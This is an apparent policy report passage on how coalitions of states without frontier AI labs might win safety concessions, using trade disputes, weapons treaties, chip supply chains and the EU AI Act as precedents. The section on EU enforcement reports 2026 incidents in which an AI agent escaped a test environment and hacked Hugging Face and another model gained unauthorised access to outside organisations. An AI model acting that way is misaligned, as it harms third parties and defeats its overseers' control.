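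The request may have done some good by pressuring companies to share technology or donate doses. Opponents of the waiver argued that factories, ingredients and skilled staff were scarcer than legal permission, and they may have been right about 2021. If so, a full waiver in October 2020 would have helped mainly by giving companies a reason to start building factories earlier. Diplomats on both sides can be satisfied with a concession even if it comes after the emergency, too late to help any patients.

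### Which tactics worked

| Coalition | What rich countries needed from it | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 2001 | Consent to a new trade round | A declaration that governments have used many times |
| Like Minded Group, 2001 | Consent to a new trade round | Promises, and a delay that proved useful |
| G20, 2003–2005 | Consent to a farm deal | Influence over the drafts of a deal that never came |
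| Cotton Four, from 2003 | Consent to the same round | An end to export subsidies, a committee and aid |
| Covid-19 waiver, 2020–2022 | Very little | A narrow decision that came too late |

Reframing helped but was not enough. Cotton and Covid-19 vaccines were both easy to present as matters of justice, yet neither campaign achieved its main aim. The medicines coalition could also veto something rich countries wanted that same week, and it asked for a concession they could accept. The Like Minded Group had the same veto at the same conference, but it demanded larger concessions, and rich countries could win its members' consent by giving up less in separate deals with them.

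The medicines coalition also asked for a clarification, which took effect at once and let each government act on its own. Thailand needed nothing further from the United States before it issued a licence. The cotton producers needed the US Congress to change its spending, and the promise they received depended on a larger deal that was never reached. AI safety is closer to the cotton case in this respect. A declaration confirming that governments may test foreign models before allowing them onto the market would resemble the medicines declaration, and a country with the necessary experts could use it without American help. But a rule that a lab must test every model before releasing it anywhere would depend on the lab's own government, just as ending cotton subsidies depended on Congress.

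### Whether AI talks offer a similar veto

In most AI safety talks, a veto would help a coalition little, because the coalition is asking for new rules and can't get them by blocking a deal. If Kenya blocked a declaration on testing, the governments that wanted it could also sign it without Kenya, since the talks usually don't require every member of a single organisation to agree.

Even at the WTO, members increasingly make agreements in smaller groups. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that two thirds of the ACP countries have joined such an agreement on investment, although the ACP group has nothing positive to say about this approach in the debate on WTO reform. Members of an AI coalition could likewise criticise exclusive deals as a group but join them individually.

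One promising exception comes from trade. In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software. They had to renew this ban every few years. In March 2026, 164 members were ready to extend it until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey objected, according to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The ban then lapsed for the first time, as the World Economic Forum reported in *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

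Because this rule had an expiry date, two governments could end it by refusing to renew it, whereas a veto usually protects existing rules. American AI companies sell their services across borders online and would presumably like the ban back, though WTO members never settled exactly what it covered. A coalition could offer to support a new ban if the United States accepted a duty to report serious AI incidents to foreign governments. The United States would give up little and gain something of commercial value, which is roughly the combination that worked for medicines.

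The United States would probably seek the same promise from countries one at a time. In 2025, for example, Indonesia and Malaysia agreed in bilateral trade deals to support a permanent ban. Third World Network, which is critical of American trade policy, says the United States used coercive tactics at the Yaoundé conference and that its bilateral deals have fragmented the trading system. Each deal makes the coalition's consent less valuable, so members would have to agree on their offer before many more of them sign one.

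## Weapons treaties: what states without the weapons achieved

Weapons talks are a closer precedent for catastrophic-risk norms than the disputes over medicines and cotton, which were about money and access. In weapons talks, a few states hold something dangerous and many others would suffer if anyone used it. States without nuclear weapons have been bargaining with nuclear powers for almost sixty years. Many governments also wrote treaties on landmines, and later on nuclear weapons, without the main military powers.

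### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that it isn't diverting nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms these members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises cooperation in developing it, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

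The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their joint draft of 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed an article listing what the nuclear states had to negotiate, including an end to tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted the article without the list. As a result, inspectors check whether non-nuclear states keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the promise to disarm has no deadline or inspectors.

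The non-nuclear states got even this much because some of them, including Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan, could have built a bomb, which made their signatures valuable. Some also refused to give up the option permanently, so Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period.

### What the 1995 extension bought

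That conference took place in New York in 1995. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension and needed the votes of non-nuclear states to get it. Canada collected signatures from over 100 countries in favour, so the result was hardly in doubt. But the nuclear states also wanted to avoid a divisive vote, which gave the remaining governments some leverage. South Africa proposed a set of disarmament principles, and Egypt and other Arab states demanded action on Israel's nuclear weapons. The conference extended the treaty without a vote, as part of a package that included these promises:

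| Promise in 1995 | Result |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Finished on time, but still not in force |
| Early agreement to stop producing material for bombs | No agreement |
| Systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals | Large American and Russian cuts, but their last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026 |
| Steps towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone |

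The test ban had the most effect. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, the five recognised nuclear states had all stopped test explosions by the end of 1996, and the pause lasted for decades. They had their own reasons to stop. The United States, for example, had already stopped in 1992 and could study its warheads with computers. But promising not to test probably made it harder to start again.

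Governments sent the proposed ban on bomb material to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked negotiations there for years. New Zealand complained in a United Nations debate that the conference requires consensus even on procedural matters and has persistently failed to do its job.

The NPT offers countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. That reward also lost some of its value in 2008, when the United States persuaded the main suppliers to let India buy the technology even though India has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

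In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small state where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to enforce Article VI by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. The Court had unanimously found in its 1996 opinion that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and conclude the talks. But only Britain, India and Pakistan accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president broke the tie.

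Non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several others had proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time, which would have let them ask for progress on disarmament before each renewal. Their threat to let the treaty lapse would never have been entirely credible, because many of them depended on it to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Still, a renewal date would have given the nuclear states a reason to show results. A coalition on AI could ask for an agreement that has to be renewed in the same way, but at much shorter intervals.

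Since 1995, members have reviewed the treaty about every five years, and the last three reviews ended without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the latest one failed on 22 May. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft forward for a decision. Russia had blocked the 2022 document over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and the United States had blocked the 2015 one over the proposed Middle East zone.

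Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that NPT review conferences should stop focusing on regional issues, because a regional issue caused the deadlock each time. That might produce an agreed document, but it wouldn't settle the underlying disagreements. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that states remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

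The treaty remains in force despite these failures, and it has done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. This is a large benefit for non-nuclear states, although most of it comes from their restraint towards one another. They have had much less influence over countries that already had the weapons.

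### The landmine treaty

In the mid-1990s, anti-personnel mines were killing or injuring thousands of civilians a year in countries such as Angola and Cambodia. Governments discussed the mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on tighter rules for using mines, but not on a ban.

A small group of governments, including Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium and South Africa, then left the consensus forum and worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the draft. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a complete ban could take full part in the final talks in Oslo, and they could settle disagreements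 by a two-thirds vote.

In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep some mines that protect anti-tank mines, and the option of delaying its obligations for nine years. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got these changes. The other governments refused them, and the United States left without signing. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed a treaty that prohibits using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines.

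The treaty was useful even without the great powers because its members had mines of their own. They have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of land.

The Mine Ban Treaty also seems to have affected countries that did not join. More than 50 countries had once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s campaigners counted only about a dozen that still made them or kept the option to. Open exports had almost stopped. China stayed out of the treaty but began voting for the annual UN resolution supporting it. The United States is known to have used only a single anti-personnel mine munition between 1992 and 2024, in Afghanistan. In 2014 it decided to follow most of the treaty's rules outside Korea.

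It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and a mobile army with precision weapons needed them less. American policy also changed with each administration. Donald Trump dropped the 2014 limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which never joined, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The treaty appears to have influenced states outside it most when they had little military use for mines.

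Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, but it and Lithuania made plans to manufacture them again. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not let a country withdraw while at war.

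About 160 countries remain in the treaty. But the withdrawals resemble the behaviour of players in the AI race experiment, who took more risks when their rival did. A government that fears its neighbour may abandon a safety norm that the neighbour never accepted.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Many of the same governments and campaigners later tried this approach on nuclear weapons, starting by changing how the weapons were discussed. Diplomats had usually focused on deterrence and strategic balance, subjects on which nuclear states had most of the expertise. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, doctors, scientists and survivors discussed what a nuclear explosion would do to people. The Red Cross concluded that nobody could provide adequate help after such an explosion. Governments didn't need classified information to take part in this discussion, and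 fallout or a collapse in harvests could affect Jamaica as well as Russia.

Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2016, the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against doing so. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, as did nearly all NATO members. The Netherlands attended because its parliament insisted. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the final text, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

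The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. It could take effect once any 50 states had ratified it, so nuclear states could not delay it as they have delayed the test ban. It came into force in January 2021. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 supporting states, apparently including some that have signed but not ratified. The members adopted nine decisions by consensus at their first review conference in late 2026, a few months after the NPT's members had failed to agree on any document. Agreement was presumably easier without nuclear-armed states present.

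Supporters argue that the treaty stigmatises the weapons, and that stigma can eventually change what governments and companies do. The large Dutch pension fund ABP cited the treaty as one reason for its 2018 decision to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2022, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and a few months later the G20, which includes Russia, declared such threats "inadmissible". In 2020, as the treaty neared 50 ratifications, the United States took it seriously enough to write to governments that had joined and urge them to withdraw.

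No country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and neither has any member of NATO. The nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and China's is growing. The 2022 statement has other possible explanations, since China and India had their own reasons to discourage Russia from using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Critics also point out that campaigners can pressure the Dutch parliament far more easily than the North Korean government, so stigma could affect democracies most. Supporters could answer that the landmine treaty changed the behaviour of states that never joined it, but most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, while nuclear states consider their weapons essential.

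So far, the ban treaty has mostly influenced wording and institutions. It gave its members a forum that nuclear states can't block and obligations to help victims of nuclear tests, but it hasn't visibly reduced any arsenal.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons under the CCW since 2014, and most of those that want a binding treaty have no advanced programme of their own. Votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee show how broad support for action is:

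| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The 2023 and 2025 counts come from *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, both by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The 2024 count comes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in favour (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These resolutions call for progress, which is easier to support than a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

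Russia voted against the resolution in 2024, and China, India and Israel were among those abstaining in that year's full Assembly vote. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the countries that opposed the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. The United States had supported the earlier resolutions but voted against the one in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained in 2024, and all four decided to leave the landmine treaty the following year. They are militarily weaker than Russia but may want these weapons to defend themselves against it.

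In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons (Geo News, 2026, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair part of the CCW's November review conference suggested a slower schedule ending in 2028.

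Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the conference's last hours. Løvold works with Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but the changes to the text are specific:

1. A majority supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
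3. During Friday night, supporters offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Governments will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General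 António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

The majority made every concession that night, and each one left Russia free to ask for another. Gosnell and Tavoni saw something similar in their experiment, where rich players asked for more after poor ones had shown restraint. Supporters of a treaty could have left and written one themselves, as Canada's group did, but they did not threaten to do so that week. They may have doubted that the threat would work. Russia preferred no treaty, so it would not have minded if they left, provided it could ignore the treaty they wrote.

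Treaty supporters could still go to the General Assembly or hold their own conference. They would probably get a strong text within a year or two, without Russia and perhaps without the United States or China. The text could stop members from buying such weapons and might make companies reluctant to sell them. It probably would not restrain an army already fighting with drones.

### Which features carry over to frontier AI

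States can negotiate faster outside a consensus forum. Canada's group needed 14 months, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. That speed would be a great advantage in making rules for a fast-changing technology. A frontier AI treaty could also take effect once a set number of states joined, so that neither the United States nor China could block it.

States without AI labs have less to offer than members of the earlier weapons treaties did. Sweden could promise not to build a bomb, and Angola could clear its own minefields, but a promise from Uganda not to build a frontier model would matter little to the United States. Some diplomats might still use the NPT as a model for offering access to computing in return for safety rules. They would have to expect states with labs to enforce the rules more strictly on others than on themselves, unless the agreement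 required inspections in both groups of states.

| | How outsiders can check | Who would lose money from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Victims and clearance teams find them | Makers of a cheap product |
| Nuclear weapons | Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, and seismometers detect tests | Government contractors |
| Autonomous weapons | Poorly, since new software can remove the human operator from a drone | Arms companies |
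| Frontier AI models | Satellites can find large data centres, but can't show what runs in them | Labs, their investors and their customers |

Inspectors verifying a limit on AI training could count advanced chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, because the chips are scarce and come from few suppliers. They would still need access to a lab's records to know what the chips were doing. They would also find a copied model harder to detect than stolen plutonium, because copying leaves the original in place.

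Secrecy is a serious obstacle, because labs guard their methods from competitors and governments guard military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that states can partly overcome it. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, including American ones, under rules that industry helped design and that let companies cover sensitive equipment. But the United States and the Soviet Union had led the effort to reach that treaty, and American law lets the president refuse, on national security grounds, an inspection requested by another country. A coalition of weak states would have to get such access from governments that hadn't already decided to give it.

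The commercial value of frontier AI makes a complete ban much harder to win than the ban on landmines, which have little civilian use. A model that helps an attacker may also help a nurse or a programmer, so campaigners would struggle to stigmatise the technology as a whole. They could more plausibly stigmatise a practice, such as releasing a model without outside tests or hiding an accident from the country it affected. Commercial value also gives outside states leverage they never had with nuclear weapons, because labs want to sell to people in countries that might join a treaty, and those countries could set conditions on the sale.

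## What states without frontier labs control, and the cost of using it

Frontier labs need other countries for chips as well as customers. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and neither the United States nor China can make the best ones without foreign suppliers.

### Who supplies what

The shares in this table are rounded estimates, mostly for 2024 and 2025, and the replacement times are rougher still.

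| Asset | Main holders | Share of supply | Time to replace | Who else would suffer if the holder withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands | 100% | A decade or more | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Most advanced processors | Taiwan | About 90% | Four years or more for a new factory | Taiwan itself and nearly every electronics company |
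| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | South Korea | About 80% | Two years or more | South Korea's largest exporters |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking | Japan | About 90% | One to several years | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of Congo | About 75% | Months from stockpiles, over a decade for a new mine | Battery makers and Congo's budget |
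| Data-centre sites and electricity | Gulf and Nordic states, among others | 12% of AI capacity is outside the United States and China | One to three years | The host's builders and power companies |
| Customers | EU and India, among others | 450 million people in the EU, 1.4 billion in India | Hard to replace | Local businesses that use the models |
| Votes in the UN General Assembly | Every member state | One of 193 each | Impossible to replace | Nobody directly |

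The Netherlands has the most complete monopoly, through ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML built a prototype in 2001, but chips made with the technology did not go on sale until almost two decades later. China is trying to catch up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype, though it had not yet made a working chip.

The Dutch government would still find this monopoly hard to use against either superpower. It has never let ASML ship these machines to China, largely because Washington objected, so it can't threaten to stop. A ban on sales to factories in the United States would do little at first, because American labs get most of their chips from Taiwan. A wider ban would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea first, then Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, and only then the labs. It would also work slowly, since factories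 could keep using the machines they already have for as long as they could maintain them. The Dutch government also doesn't fully control the machines, because ASML makes their light sources in San Diego and, according to Brookings, American export rules reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

Japan's chemicals also go largely to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Those two countries make the parts that American AI companies would miss soonest, but both depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan's share of that production is shrinking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

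In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea responded by building up its own industry. A government may therefore have more leverage when it threatens to withhold an input than after it has done so.

Some bottlenecks are less obvious. Liu notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest producer of the raw material. But to tell whether this gave it any leverage, a government would need to know which grade of silicon goes into AI chips and who else could purify it.

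Minerals give weak states less leverage over AI labs than they seem to. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price more than doubled, which shows that a poor country can move a world market. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so a shortage would affect car makers long before AI labs. China has most of the leverage that minerals offer, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and nearly all its gallium, which matter more to electronics than cobalt does.

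Data-centre sites are easier to replace. Chatham House suggests that Gulf states could use their abundant energy, and Nordic states their cool climates, to build computing capacity together. But these countries compete for the same investment, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi needs American chips that Washington can refuse to license. Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* reports that in November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. If companies built at home to avoid the tax, foreign governments would have fewer data centres to set conditions on.

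States that host data centres can still refuse bad terms. During Trump's visit, the Philippine government declined for the time being to sign a deal that would have put new data centres in the country under American law. The refusal protected Philippine authority over the sites, but the companies could presumably build elsewhere.

### What small states have

Small states own almost none of these inputs. Iceland has cheap electricity, but so do Norway and Sweden. The Caribbean island of Anguilla, a British territory, controls the .ai web domain and earns tens of millions of dollars a year from it, but a lab that lost its .ai address could use another.

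The main asset of states without frontier labs is their votes in the UN General Assembly. The Forum of Small States, an informal UN group that Singapore founded in 1992, has 108 members. That is more than half of the Assembly, so they could pass an ordinary resolution if they all voted together, though not one that needed a two-thirds majority. They could use a resolution to create a committee on AI accidents or to seek a court opinion, but not to order an American lab to test a model.

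States also have votes in bodies that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization, where each participating country has one vote. But few small states can spare engineers for years of meetings about how to test software. If a coalition paid for a shared team of experts, its members could use their votes to gain some influence over the standards that labs use.

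### What the EU can do to AI companies

The EU has used access to its market as leverage more than anyone else, by setting conditions for selling there. Its 2024 AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

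Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out its powers:

1. It can demand technical documents and other information from a developer.
2. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.
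3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A company under investigation can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding.

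So far, the European Commission has used only the first power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it had described discussions with developers as its first tool of choice. By early September, it had also sent selected developers formal requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

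Two such incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first real test of the law. An OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

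*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes plans for formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers it. If they are right, the EU can set conditions for a model on sale but has much less power over an experiment in California that goes wrong, even if the agent breaks into a European hospital's computers.

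The AI Office is also small. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Whether companies would change their models everywhere

States outside the EU would benefit from the AI Act if companies complied with it everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford called such compliance the "Brussels effect". It depends on whether a company saves money by selling one version of its product worldwide.

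Suppose a lab earns a profit of 20 a year in the EU and 80 elsewhere. It can comply with an EU rule everywhere, comply only in the EU, or leave the EU and lose the 20. The costs below are invented, but they show why the lab's choice depends on the rule.

| EU rule | Cost of complying only in the EU | Cost of complying everywhere | Lab's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model before release | 2 | 2 | Comply everywhere |
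| Block certain outputs | 2 | 8 | Comply only in the EU |
| Cap the model's abilities | 25 | 30 | Leave the EU |

Testing a model costs the same however many countries the lab sells it in, because every country gets the same model. If the lab finds a fault and fixes it before release, users in Uganda benefit as much as users in France. But a lab can switch on an output filter for European users alone. A cap on the model's abilities would cost the lab so much that it would rather give up European customers than accept it.

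If India, Japan and others formed a coalition with the EU, leaving their markets would cost the lab 40, and it would no longer choose to leave. But building a weaker model for the coalition (25) would still cost less than capping every model (30). The lab could keep developing the stronger model and using it at home, so a larger market would not be enough to enforce a limit on development.

Companies' past behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. Apple moved its iPhones to the EU's required charging port worldwide in 2023, since making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which meant the law did not cover them.

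AI companies have also sometimes changed their products worldwide after one state acted, and sometimes withheld them from a regulated market. In 2023, weeks after Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy, OpenAI let users around the world keep their conversations out of its training data. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models excluded companies and people based in the EU.

Countries much poorer than Italy have tried this too. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make deepfakes. The company tightened some image-editing rules for everyone and blocked other features only where they were illegal. All three countries restored access within weeks. Their blocks can't fully explain the worldwide change, since British and Californian authorities were investigating Grok at the same time.

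The AI Act's effect on frontier safety is similarly hard to isolate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, and they test the same models they sell elsewhere. But they had published safety policies before the law applied to them. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, also notes that a California law has required incident reports from frontier developers since January 2026. The EU has probably made it harder for companies to drop these practices, but there is little evidence that it has made a lab delay or cancel a model.

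### Writing AI rules into trade agreements

Most countries have much smaller markets than the EU, so they would have to set conditions jointly. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* proposes doing this through trade agreements, so that a country that broke the AI rules would risk losing access to its partners' markets. It suggests building on the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia, which has binding provisions on data flows but treats AI only as an area of cooperation. Regional groups could make similar AI provisions binding and add them to larger agreements such as the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact.

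Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. The agreement sets common rules on payments, data flows, cybersecurity and AI, and should take effect in May 2027, 180 days after the signing.

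ASEAN's new digital agreement is unlikely to constrain a frontier lab soon. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* describes the AI part as cooperation. The first projects are likely to be digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents. Countries that are ready can start projects while others wait. That flexibility helped ten or so very different governments agree, but a lab could ignore a safety rule that only Singapore was ready to apply.

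Digital trade agreements can make safety rules harder to enforce. Abu Hassan (2026) reports that the ASEAN agreement covers source code protection. In other agreements, such clauses usually stop governments from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of sale, often with an exception for regulators' investigations. Without a broad exception, a government might break its own trade agreement if it inspected a model the way the EU can. A coalition should therefore settle the wording of this exception before it negotiates anything more ambitious on AI.

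Neither the United States nor China belongs to ASEAN or the CPTPP, so an agreement within either bloc would not oblige them to regulate their labs. Members could still apply the same entry conditions to American and Chinese models. But the United States is putting digital clauses into its own trade deals. Its October 2025 deal with Malaysia, for example, included a duty for Malaysia to consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement that would jeopardise essential American interests.

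Governments don't always give way to pressure from technology companies. In February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, an American industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium on it (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Vietnam went ahead, but it gave systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. The law deals mainly with harm from AI decisions about people, and such rules cost companies less than limits on their best models would.

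### What retaliation could cost

Canada's digital services tax shows how quickly the United States can make a government change course. The first payments of the 3% tax, due on 30 June 2025, would have cost American technology companies about $2 billion. Trump ended trade talks with Canada on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose from a trade war than it could collect in tax.

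That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December, the EU fined Musk's social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms. The US government then threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming the AI company Mistral among others, and denied a visa to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law. These threats resemble the ones that helped delay the shipping charge.

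A safety rule might provoke a milder reaction than a tax. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, a Chatham House comment, notes that Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. An incident-reporting duty that applied equally to Chinese companies would be hard to portray as an attack on American ones. But compliance with the order is voluntary, and Washington may object to foreign inspectors even when it approves of the tests.

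China can retaliate too. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared losing technology. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and car makers in several countries soon ran short of simple chips that cost a few cents each. The Netherlands, which has the strongest monopoly in chipmaking, gave way and suspended its order in November, less than two months after taking control.

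Cloud computing is another weakness. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70% of Europe's cloud services, so many European offices keep their files and software on American companies' servers. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Even so, other governments could see how sanctions on a few officials might disrupt an institution that depends on American software.

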